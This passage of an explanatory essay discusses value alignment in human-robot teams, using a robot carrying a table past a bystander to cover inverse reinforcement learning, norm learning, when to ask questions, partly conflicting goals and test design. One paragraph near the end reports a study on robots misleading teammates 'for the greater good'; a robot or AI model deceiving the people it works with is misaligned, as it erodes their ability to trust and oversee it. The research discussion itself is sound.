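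Someone also has to choose the standards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes principles that people with different values could all endorse after a fair discussion, or approximations of those principles when time and computing power are short. One attraction is that the approach stops any one party from imposing its view. In the table example, it would give the bystander a say, which neither the designer's scores nor the partner's preferences do.

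Engineers then have to turn a principle into a requirement they can test. For example, "respect bystanders" might become "stop if anyone is within a metre of the table's path". In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out a process for deciding on such requirements, validating them, building them in and verifying the result.

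*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two agents trained in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One earned rewards only for the task, while the other also earned rewards for being predictable and for following other principles drawn from human norms. The agent trained only on the task performed worse and did not develop the norm-like behaviour.

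*Reading the Room* (2026) argues that AI systems should follow a community's norms as they change, rather than a fixed set of preferences. But it found that language models also tended to copy behaviour that was not part of any norm, so a robot that learned from one team might treat that team's odd habits as rules.

### Narrowing the possibilities with varied tasks

Testing a robot in more settings can reveal much that can't be learned from one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides the ambiguity about which rewards explain behavior into a harmless part, such as whether rewards are counted in ones or tens, and a part that observing behavior in new environments can resolve. If the learner can choose the environments, the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the precision required.

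The doorway example shows why a few tests can be enough. If an engineer knows that w is between 0 and 64, they can stage a close pass in which waiting would carry an extra penalty of 32. If the robot waits, w is above 32, and if it goes ahead, w is below 32. Each test halves the range, so six tests narrow it to a width of 1. The engineer can use a dummy instead of a person.

Under stronger assumptions, two environments may be enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that they typically are if the agent mixes better and worse actions in one exact mathematical pattern. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar result for two experts with the same reward if their environments differ enough, but notes that people do not follow this idealised model of behaviour.

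Even if a person deliberately teaches the robot, this variety is still needed. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the cooperative game in which a person teaches a robot their reward covers only one environment, so the reward remains ambiguous. The variety also has to include the features that matter. If a robot practised with a thousand tables, doors and partners but never met a bystander, the weight it gives to safety could still be anything.

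### When uncertainty makes a robot ask

A robot that is unsure what people value has a reason to find out before it acts. Suppose the table-carrying robot thinks its partner's safety weight is equally likely to be 0 or 20. Going steadily past the bystander then has an expected cost of 15 + 10 = 25, and waiting has a cost of 26. A robot that cannot ask therefore goes ahead.

Suppose the robot can ask its partner a question that takes two seconds. If the answer is 0, it goes ahead, with a loss of 15. If the answer is 20, it waits, with a loss of 26. The average loss is 20.5, or 22.5 with the time for the question. Asking is better than going ahead without asking, as it would be for any question that took less than 4.5 seconds.

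Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as cautious in this way. It does not assume that a preference from one context applies in another. But, as in the experiments on learning people's values, the robot can ask only about things its designers included. If they left out w, or set it to 0 with no uncertainty, the robot would go ahead without asking.

A robot that asks questions may still fail to learn what matters. Lindley and colleagues note that language models can clear up an ambiguous word while missing a deeper disagreement about the task.

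The robot may also be asking the wrong person. Its partner is holding one end of a heavy table and wants to put it down, but the person in the doorway has more at stake in a close pass, and the partner has no right to accept the risk for them.

### When goals partly conflict

So far the robot has lacked information, but sometimes the partners want different things. The IEEE RO-MAN workshop on partial alignment covered such cases, with topics including learning from conflicting feedback, planning around people who are not cooperating, and detecting a mismatch during the work.

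Partial alignment can be hard to notice. Suppose the robot's safety weight is 5 and its partner would set it at 20. Both would wait if waiting added a penalty of 3, and both would go ahead if it added 30. They disagree only when the added penalty is between 5 and 20, so a team that met only very short and very long delays would appear perfectly aligned.

A robot also needs to tell a conflict from a misunderstanding. If its partner pushes the other way because they do not know about the sensor, an explanation may solve the problem. But if the removal firm has told the robot to hurry and the customer wants to protect the walls, an explanation will only make the disagreement clearer. Someone then has to decide whose wishes count, and the robot cannot settle that by inferring those wishes more accurately.

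Knowing a teammate's mind well also makes it easier to deceive them, so it does not guarantee good faith. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) asked people whether it was acceptable to mislead a teammate for the greater good. Opinions were split between strongly for and strongly against, and people were more comfortable with the deception when the teammate was a robot. Given this split, a robot designed to share "human values" on this question would have to side with one group over the other.

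### What further evidence would help

Better evidence about value alignment would come from changing the conditions after a team has converged. The table task could include changes like these:

| What changes | Example | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Someone stands in the doorway | Whether the robot's objective covers more than the training did |
| The partners' interests | The firm gains from speed and the customer from care | Whose wishes count when the robot cannot satisfy both |
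| Effects on third parties | The quickest route blocks a ramp that a wheelchair user needs | Whether the robot counts costs to people outside the team |
| The incentives | The designers double the bonus for speed, or partners stop rating the robot | Whether good behaviour depended on the earlier rewards |

Before each test, researchers should write down the rival objectives that fit the robot's behaviour so far and what each one predicts. A test is useful only if the predictions differ. If a robot whose objective ignores safety would also stop, perhaps because the table would not fit past the person, then stopping does not show whether the robot's objective includes safety. Researchers should also record what the robot detected, so that they do not mistake a failure of detection for a bad objective.

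Testing a robot in one new setting would not be enough to show alignment beyond the original task. People's willingness to adapt in the table task only weakly predicted what they did in the hallway task, and there is no reason to assume that a robot's learned objective will transfer more reliably. Tests should include settings that the robot's designers did not choose.

Researchers will also need to survey people outside the team. Studies of human-robot teams usually survey the person who worked with the robot, who can say whether it was a good partner but not whether the person in the doorway felt safe as the table went past.
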